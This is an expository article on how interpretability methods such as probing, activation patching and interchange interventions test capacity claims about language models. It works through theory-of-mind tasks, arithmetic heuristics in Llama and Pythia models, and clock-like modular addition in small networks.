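# Mechanistic evidence for cognitive capacities in language models

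## Why passing a psychological test does not show how a model passed it

Psychologists cannot observe a cognitive capacity directly, so they infer it from tasks that a person without the capacity should get wrong. In recent years researchers have given many of the same tasks to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from large collections of text to predict the next word. Many models pass, and a pass is often the basis for a capacity claim, meaning a claim that a model has a cognitive ability, such as adding numbers or tracking beliefs, and does not merely score well on a test of it. Whether the pass supports the claim depends on how the model reached its answers, which some researchers now try to determine by examining and changing the model's internals.

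The Sally-Anne task is a standard test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. A child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and that Anne then moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is now in the box. Psychologists take this answer as evidence of theory of mind because the child seems to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally believes it is.

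A child could also answer correctly by an alternative route, which is a way of getting the right answers without the capacity the test is designed to measure. Experimenters try to exclude such routes with behavioral controls, which are changes to the test items that make an alternative route and the capacity give different answers. The basic story already excludes one route, since a child who names the marble's present place says "box" and fails. Experimenters also ask where the marble was at the start and where it is now, to detect children who have lost track of the story and are guessing. Some children might habitually name the first place they heard about. They would fail a version in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, because the right answer is then the box.

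Experimenters drew up this list of routes with young children in mind. A four-year-old has a short memory, little practice with stories of this kind and no knowledge of developmental psychology. Once confusion, guessing and simple habits are ruled out, few explanations for a pass remain besides the capacity itself. Independent evidence also supports crediting the child with the capacity. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that theory of mind in people appears early, applies specifically to agents and can vary independently of general intelligence. They argue that a test validated on people is valid only given such background assumptions about the people who take it.

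None of these assumptions carries over to a language model. The training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, almost certainly included false-belief stories, as Millière and Buckner note, along with much other text in which someone leaves, something moves, and the person returns with an outdated idea of where it is. A model could pass the test by using any regularity in that text that correlates with the right answer. Behavioral controls can rule out only the regularities that someone has thought of, and nobody has a complete list of the others or an argument that the list is finite.

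In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, then a leading model, solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model gave a 99 percent probability that the story would continue with Sam believing the bag is full of chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent. The model still gave "chocolate" 95 percent, and it gave 87 percent when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

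GPT-3.5 is long out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests, though small changes to the format can still cause them to fail. Ullman expected later models to pass his variations and explained why that would not end the dispute. If researchers publish a systematic set of variations, it can enter the next model's training data. A model that covers the space of possible examples more densely will then do better, but researchers still won't know what it has learned.

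### Competence, performance and the lookup table

Cognitive scientists address this problem by distinguishing competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what a person or system does on a particular occasion under particular constraints. The linguist Noam Chomsky used this distinction in 1965 to argue that slips of the tongue and failures of memory reveal little about a speaker's knowledge of grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to artificial systems.

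The distinction between passing a test and having the capacity it is meant to measure applies to failures too, though sceptics about language models usually use it to discount successes. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes later work in which stating this inference explicitly removed many of the errors. The story may therefore have tested knowledge about containers more than knowledge about beliefs. This explanation fits less well with the story in which Sam wrote the label herself, since that story does not depend on seeing through a container. A model that succeeds once the inference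 is stated may also still reach the answer by some means other than reasoning about beliefs. The format of a test can hide a capacity as well. Van Duijn and colleagues mention models that cannot respond in the form a false-belief test requires but still give the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

The philosopher Ned Block made the classic argument that behavioral testing alone could not settle how a system produces its behavior, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine with a database of all possible conversations. Whenever someone types something, the machine searches the database for the conversation so far and returns the reply stored there. It converses like an intelligent person, but only by running this search. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he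 called psychologism. His definition allows for two systems that process information differently even though they behave alike and would have behaved alike if their inputs had been different. A behavioral control tests what a system does when the input changes, so no such control could tell these two systems apart.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a critical reply to the argument, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its processing. Language models are not lookup tables in any case. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

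The dispute over Block's machine hardly matters when testing an actual model. Block needed two systems that agree on every possible input, but a researcher has only a few hundred or a few thousand items, and many different processes give the same answers to those. These processes cover a wide range between the lookup table and the capacity. One is what Millière and Buckner describe as interpolation, where a model answers correctly when an item is similar enough to examples it has seen and fails when it is not. Ullman compared this to a machine that gets a hundred small products such as 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be 99 percent, but that would not mean it had learned 99 percent of multiplication.

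### Finding the route instead of excluding the others

Millière and Buckner concluded in 2024 that serious research on the capacities of language models should also study how the models process information, because inputs and outputs alone are not enough evidence of what happens in between. To infer a capacity by ruling out alternatives, a researcher must list every other way the model could have produced its answers and control for each. This list is unnecessary if the researcher can show which computation produced the answers, because a method the model did not use on the test items cannot explain its score on them.

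Researchers are looking for a mechanism, meaning the parts of a model and the steps they carry out that together produce a behavior. Their standard of proof comes from the interventionist account of causation in the philosophy of science, under which X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Biologists apply this standard when they disable a gene or stimulate a small region of the brain. Neural networks are in some ways easier to study because anyone with access to a network can record and overwrite every number in it.

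In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner call for both behavioral experiments with new items and careful controls, and interventions that reveal which internal processes cause the model's performance. Using mechanistic evidence to supplement behavioral testing is more defensible than using it as a replacement, because an intervention shows how a model handled the inputs under study, and only further testing can show whether it handles other inputs in the same way. Even after finding a mechanism, researchers still have to decide what kind of computation would count as, say, tracking a belief.

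Outside researchers can intervene only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most frontier models are closed.

### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 entries and the network has 12 layers. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the model computes internally while processing an input. Activations depend on the input, but the model's parameters stay the same from one input to the next.

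Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons make most of the additions to the stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and adds a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance, to the stream. An MLP neuron is a single unit in the part of a layer that processes each position separately. To continue "Sally will look for her marble in the" with "basket", a model needs attention heads to bring information about Sally and the marble to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

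A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Probing leaves the model unchanged, while the remaining tools intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. If performance collapses, the component mattered, but researchers can infer little from the collapse alone about what it contributed. It is also hard to interpret an ablation that changes little. Millière and Buckner report in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that researchers can switch off many attention heads with little visible effect, which suggests that some heads are redundant.

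Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the one the model computed on another input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as equivalent terms. Patching is more informative than ablation because the researcher can predict which new answer should appear if a hypothesis about the activation is correct.

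Researchers often use the term "circuit" for the subset of a model's components that they think carries out a task. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure the share of the full model's behavior on the task that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. In the simplest case, if the full model solves 90 out of 100 sums and the circuit solves 81, its faithfulness is 90 percent. High faithfulness means that the researchers have found the right components, but not that they know what those components compute.

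To show how a model passed a test, researchers need a hypothesis in the form of an algorithm and a way to compare that algorithm with the network. Causal abstraction is a match between the two in which changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. An alignment map defines this correspondence by specifying which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. A perfect match is rare in practice, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper, shows that the simpler question of which components carry an input's effect to the output, whether studied by ablation or interchange, is a special case of the same framework. Terms vary across this literature. For example, *Combining Causal Models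 for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) calls IIA "faithfulness".

### Behavior, decodable information and information in use

With these tools researchers can collect evidence of three grades. Van Duijn and colleagues call them behavioral, representational and mechanistic.

Subject-verb agreement, an example from Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, illustrates all three kinds of evidence. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Doing this reliably is behavioral evidence. If a probe can read from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural, that information can be decoded. When researchers erased this information from a model's activations, its agreement got worse, which is evidence that the model had been using the information.

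A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. This gap is easy to overlook because the probe's success looks like a discovery about the model. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and recovering the word from the ripples. Good enough instruments might make this possible, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A powerful probe can also learn to compute the answer itself from whatever information the activations contain.

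In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small network that encodes a value it does not use. The network adds three numbers x, y and z and has three hidden units. The first holds x + y, the second holds x + y + z, and the third holds z. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two, so the partial sum in the first unit has no effect on any answer. A probe on that unit still recovers x + y without error, which could easily lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

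Van Duijn and colleagues judge that the behavioral evidence for theory of mind is extensive, but that evidence of the other two grades is sparse. Philosophical theories of representation often also require that a state that represents something be able to misrepresent it, a condition Millière and Buckner include in their chapter on interventionist methods. An interchange intervention comes close to deliberately creating a case of misrepresentation, because it gives a network an internal value that is wrong for its current input.

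### One interchange intervention worked by hand

Suppose that a network adds three numbers correctly and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then the third. Geiger and colleagues used this example in 2021 to explain the method. As an algorithm, the hypothesis has two steps:

S = x + y
output = S + z

On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9 and outputs 15. The intervention runs the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but sets S to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6). The second step then adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. This is not the correct sum for either input, so a network that simply computes the right total from its input would not be expected to output it.

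The researcher now does the same to the network. The hypothesis has to specify where the network supposedly holds S, such as one group of neurons in one layer. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activation there, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activation there with the recorded one, and runs the later layers as usual.

If the network also outputs 12, the result supports the hypothesis, because a different output would have counted against it. The copied activation carried something about 4 and 5 into the new computation, and the later layers combined it with the 3 from the original input. The same test can be applied to the Sally-Anne task, where S corresponds to the place Sally believes the marble is. A researcher would take the activation suspected of encoding her belief from a story where she watched the move, copy it into a story where she did not, and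 check whether the model's answer changes from "basket" to "box".

However, a single output of 12 does not show which two numbers the activation carries. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the total. The network would also output 12 if the activation carried x and z, or y and z. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 9), gives a different output for each pair. The table lists these outputs for the input (1, 2, 3).

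| What the copied activation carries into the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x and y | 12 | 13 |
| x and z | 12 | 15 |
| y and z | 12 | 16 |
| x, y and z | 15 | 19 |

This is why Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs, and why researchers who don't find full agreement report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over many pairs. The network with the idle partial sum clearly fails. Overwriting its first hidden unit leaves the output at 6, and overwriting the second gives 15. With the first unit as S, its IIA for the hypothesis is 6.7 percent for digits drawn at random, which is how often two pairs of digits happen to have the same sum.

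Even when the outputs match on every pair, the activation might not hold the sum of x and y. It might hold the two numbers separately, with the model adding them later. Copying the activation would then move both numbers at once, and every output would still match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a case like this in 2023. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. One activation had an IIA of 100 percent as a representation of whether the one word entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal"), but they could split it into separate representations of the two words. A second network compared two pairs of objects and decided whether both or neither of the pairs matched. No such split was possible there, and the network did represent the abstract relation "same" or "different" for each pair. After a successful swap, it is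 therefore worth trying to swap the activation's parts separately.

If the network does not output 12, it does not hold S at that place in that form, but it may still hold S elsewhere or spread across several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for the logical "and", which is right on all four possible inputs. They first took each of its two hidden units to stand for one of the two arguments. When the first unit's value from the input (true, true) is copied into a run on (false, true), the algorithm gives "true" but the network gives "false". This happens because each unit mixes the two arguments. If the pair of hidden values is rotated by 20 degrees before the swap and rotated back afterwards, every swap succeeds. The rotation changes the alignment map but not the network. Distributed alignment search, the method they introduced, learns a suitable rotation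 automatically, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in a Llama model, describes it in much the same terms. However, when researchers are free to choose the map, one network can pass for an implementation of several different algorithms.

Real networks often give a mixed result. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers (x, y and z) between 1 and 10 until it made no mistakes, then tested where in the network each partial sum could be found. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In between, "x + y first" fitted the swaps better than the other two orders, probably because the model reads from left to right and has not seen z when it processes y, but it still fitted only some of them. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of, say, 70 percent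 is mostly right or a misleading description of what the network does. They let different inputs fall under different algorithms, reasoning that by a given layer the network has got further with some inputs than with others. On a second task, evaluating short logical formulas, one such combination accounted for 75 percent of the inputs without a failed swap, while each algorithm alone accounted for half or fewer.

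## Arithmetic by many small rules: the Llama and Pythia studies

Arithmetic is a good first case for testing a capacity claim by intervention, because the possible ways to reach a right answer are easy to state. A model that completes "226 - 68 =" with "158" may have memorized the answer during training. It may subtract column by column from right to left, borrowing where necessary, as children learn to do at school. Or it may use a method that isn't taught in schools. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the computation to individual MLP neurons. They concluded that the models they studied rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to only some problems.

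The study tested four open-weight models with no extra training on arithmetic: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was two numbers with an operator between them, followed by an equals sign. The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The Llama models treat every whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token, and the study used only problems whose answers also fit into one token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step rather than digit by digit.

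To find the components behind correct answers, Nikankin and colleagues also left out the problems a model got wrong. This excluded few problems for Llama3-8B, which solves about 95 percent of them. Pythia-6.9B solves only 43 percent overall and 4 percent of the subtractions, so its results cover a minority of the problems.

### From components to single neurons

The search began with activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on a problem such as "226 - 68 =", replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP layer with its output on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved. Let r be the original answer (158) and r′ the other one (38), and let P and P* be the probabilities before and after the swap. The effect of the component is

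E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

If a swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, then E = ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A component that is not involved in the arithmetic has an effect near zero.

In Llama3-8B, few attention heads had a large effect. Three of them were used for all four operators, and each copied one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication needed twenty. The first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's own position, for example through a neuron that is active for numbers ending in 8. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then work at the last position, where a probe could read the correct answer from layer 16 of 32 onward. The probe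 could not reliably read it at any other position.

To test whether these components are enough, Nikankin and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, where a logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. NL(model) is 1 because the intact model solves all of these problems, and NL(nothing) is the value when every component is set to its average. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

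A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still give wrong answers, so the 96 percent is not the share of problems it solves. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a score of 19 and a wrong answer a score of 20, and NL(nothing) is 0.5. NL(circuit) is then 0.95 and faithfulness is 0.9, although the circuit's answer is wrong. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by defining faithfulness as the share of the full model's correct answers that a reduced model still gets right. They reduced Llama-3-8B differently, by restricting when information can move between positions, and its faithfulness was 85 percent for adding two numbers and 71 percent for multiplying them.

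Nikankin and colleagues patched one neuron at a time within the late MLP layers and ranked the neurons by effect. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar for GPT-J with a measure based on accuracy. When they kept 1 percent of its neurons and set the others to their averages, the model still completed 80 percent of the addition prompts. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so Nikankin and colleagues treated the operators as four separate circuits from this point on. Each circuit contains 3,200 neurons, 200 in each of 16 layers.

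### How the rules combine on 226 − 68

Each MLP neuron has a fixed vector that the model multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. Researchers can convert this vector into token scores to see which answers the neuron makes more likely. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the important neurons and plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers.

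They call such a neuron a direct heuristic. Its activation depends on both numbers, and its output favors answers that fit. An indirect heuristic depends on only one of the numbers, and its output often carries information for later layers instead of favoring particular answers. On "226 - 68 =", an indirect neuron might be active because 226 is even. This alone doesn't narrow down the answer, but a later neuron that also receives a signal that 68 is even could raise the scores of all even answers.

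The table below shows how four direct rules could single out 158. The study describes these kinds of rules, but the selection and the numbers are invented for illustration. Each rule adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits it, whereas real neurons add different amounts.

| Rule for the result | 158 | 153 | 156 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lies between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
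| is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has a 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rule also supports many wrong answers, and 158 comes out ahead only because no other number fits all four.

To find out how many neurons follow such rules, Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of rule types. A rule can concern the range, remainder or digit pattern of either number in the problem or of the result. Two further types cover problems with two equal numbers and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results. If a rule applies to 5,000 problems, for example, an algorithm finds the 5,000 problems on which the neuron is most active. (For a direct rule, it finds the problems on which the neuron most raises the correct answer's score.) If the two sets overlap by more than 60 percent, the neuron is labeled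 with that rule. A neuron can have several labels. The procedure labeled 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator.

The 91 percent figure depends on human choices. Nikankin and colleagues identified the types by looking at activation plots, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model this way. The single threshold is also much easier to pass for broad rules than for narrow ones. Half of all problems begin with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to parity would still overlap by about 50 percent with a rule for even first numbers. For a rule about a particular remainder after division by 11, the overlap by chance is about 9 percent.

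### Removing the rules

Two ablation experiments test whether the labels describe anything the model depends on. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues removed one rule at a time. For a rule such as "the first number is even", they set all neurons with that label to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and the drop was generally smaller on the others.

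The table shows why removing one rule doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Without the rule for even results, 153 ties with 158, but a real model has further rules that can break the tie. Some neurons also stay inactive on problems that their rule covers, so removing them has no effect on those problems.

In the second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem. They identified every rule that fits the problem's numbers and correct answer, then removed the neurons that best match those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit the problem. In Pythia, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

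Both experiments measure accuracy directly, so they avoid the weakness of the faithfulness score. They show that different neurons matter for different kinds of problem, as expected if the model uses these rules. They are less informative about how the neurons work together. A neuron counts as direct partly because it raises the score of the correct answer, so removing the best direct neurons would lower accuracy whether they belong to a loose collection or to an organized procedure.

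Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B had solved with 50 that it had not. On average, more neurons had labels that fit the unsolved problems. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because its bag of heuristics had too few rules for some problems. Together, however, those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the unsolved problems. This fits the idea that the model fails when its rules raise that score too little, but both the difference and the sample were small.

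Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training, so researchers could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step 143,000. The neurons of the finished model acquired their rules gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would keep their rules to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rule neurons' total contribution. Removing the neurons whose rules fit a problem destroyed accuracy at every stage examined. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues infer that a second, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. This inference applies only from step 23,000 onward and only to problems that Pythia could solve.

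### Stored sums and the column method

These results are strong evidence against a table of stored answers. Two numbers from 0 to 300 give 90,601 different additions, and a model that looked them up would have to distinguish each one from all the others. But the important neurons respond to broad classes of problems, and removing a class of neurons mainly hurts performance on the problems that fit it. Some answers may still be memorized, perhaps using the 9 percent of neurons that match no rule.

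The case against the school method is weaker. That method finds the last digit first and carries into the next column if necessary. Nikankin and colleagues found no such sequence, but they were looking for rules in single neurons, and a procedure could be spread over many neurons that each look like a simple rule. Their account also doesn't explain how a neuron becomes active for results between 150 and 180, which already requires an estimate of the difference between the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by rotating representations of numbers, which would partly explain this.

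Some evidence suggests that a model represents the carries that the column method needs. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is tuned to follow instructions. By layer 19, the probes detected almost perfectly whether an addition involved a carry in a given column. Yan takes this as a sign that the model computes the answer instead of recalling it. But the study did not intervene on the carries, so the model may represent them without using them, as Geiger and colleagues' small network did with a partial sum.

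### Neurons sorted by digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the idea of an unordered bag of rules in *Modular Arithmetic*. They looked for neurons that distinguish between calculations in one column, such as 7 + 1 and 7 + 2 in the units, and found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Olmo 2 7B. They then swapped the activations of one group between two problems. For example, the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 go into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. If the group controls only the last digit, the model should answer 573, which is wrong for both problems.

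On additions in Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group produced the predicted answer in 51 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70B model, between 15 and 33.5 percent. When a swap changed the probabilities, most of the added probability went to the answer with only the intended digit altered. The model therefore has some organization by digit, but the swaps often failed, and the groups are large. On average, about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed for high faithfulness.

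Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the simple rules are parts of these digit groups. In a small exploratory analysis, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The example rules for 158 can be read this way too, because an even result that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8. On this view, the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labeled do follow their rules, but it would be wrong to call the collection unordered.

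Column addition requires carrying as well as digit groups. Baeumel and colleagues kept carries out of their main experiments and tested them separately. They moved the units activations from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231. The units digits of the first problem add up to 12, so column addition should write 2 and carry 1, giving 582. In tests of this kind, the answer without the carry (here 572) gained much more probability than the answer with it. The digit groups apparently do not contain the carry, so some other part of the model must supply it.

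*Arithmetic in the Wild* also found more order than the word "bag" suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero reduced accuracy on additions of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 percent. The model uses many of the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Removing only these two shifts probability from the right answer to neighboring numbers of the wrong parity, much as 153 catches up with 158 in the table when the rule for even results is removed.

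### Other formats and larger numbers

Nikankin and colleagues used only bare expressions, but accuracy can depend strongly on how a problem is written. In the closest replication of their study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) report that Llama-3.2-1B solved 21 percent of 2,520 multiplications written as ordinary expressions and 73 percent of the same problems written as Python code. They identified the important neurons separately for expressions, code and word problems in three Llama models, and found a small set that was important in all three formats.

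For problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, they then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplications, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from the state of its neurons. But activations copied from a successful run may already encode the answer. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use these neurons in either format, but it does not explain why their activations were wrong in the failed run.

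The rule labels were less stable than the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, although the types overlapped considerably. Naganna and colleagues also kept two limitations of the original design by searching for the neurons using only problems the model solved and by measuring faithfulness on normalized scores.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used a different method for finding circuits on five models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They report similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit when the model had to spell out the expression without calculating it. This supports the view that the components serve calculation and not just the reading of numerals, though it does not test whether the neurons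 follow simple rules.

None of this work shows how the rules would handle numbers that take up several tokens. A model that writes an answer from left to right has to account for a carry before it reaches the column that causes it. In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the units, two places to the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that all the tested models look only one digit ahead, however they split numbers into tokens, and that this limits their ability to add several numbers at once. Models seem to use similar partial shortcuts in multiplication. According to *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, they quickly learn the first and last digits of a product, which they can often get from a few digits of the input, and have the most trouble with the middle digits.

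A model that does arithmetic well within a limited range of numbers may still fail outside it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-1B model with extra training on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digit of each of the two numbers from the model's activations, but found almost no trace of the last digit of their sum. The paper argues that training on a finite set of problems can produce orderly internal structure without a procedure that works outside the training range. Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found would probably extend to larger numbers better than others. A neuron for even results could in principle help with a sum of any size, but one for results between 150 and 180 would not help with a sum in the thousands.

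## Addition by rotation and by parallel estimates

A rule such as "the result is even" applies to every second number, and "the result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5" applies to every fifth. Rules that repeat at a fixed interval can be pictured on a circle. If the whole numbers run around a circle with ten positions, then 5, 15 and 95 share a position, each step is a turn of 36 degrees, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Researchers have found this kind of computation in small networks trained only to add, and more recently in pretrained language models, so the small rules in the Llama and Pythia models may be parts of a more general procedure.

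### Adding on a circle

The small networks learned modular addition, in which results start again at zero when they reach a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network that language models use) to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized these and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to solve nearly all the others, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

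From the finished network, Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the following procedure. The network represents a number a as a point on a circle with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, determines how far the point moves when a increases by 1. The network then combines the points for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

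cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle separates some answers poorly. With k = 14, each step covers 14/113 of a full turn, so eight steps cover 112/113 and end almost where they began. An answer that is 8 too high therefore scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 8 too high scores only 1.4.

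The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. Scores of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's actual scores.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and described a second one. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. The second network could not easily multiply cosines and sines, which the clock requires. They concluded that it averaged the two points instead, a method they called the pizza.

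A clock face shows how averaging can be used to add. Both 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 lead to 1 o'clock. The point halfway between 7 and 6 lies near the rim, and the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies near the center on the other side. Both points are on the line through the center from half past six to half past twelve. Every pair of hours that adds up to 1 o'clock has its midpoint on this line, so the line identifies the answer.

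The method fails for numbers that lie exactly opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general the pizza gives an answer c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor shrinks as the two points move apart. For single circles in the network with fixed attention, this formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. The network solved 33 percent of the sums with only one circle left and 91 percent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

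The two types of network learned the same sums from the same data, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that they use different methods. If the methods did differ, the networks would be a small real example of the problem Block raised with his imaginary machine. The researchers downloaded one network of each type from the original study and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging produces, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

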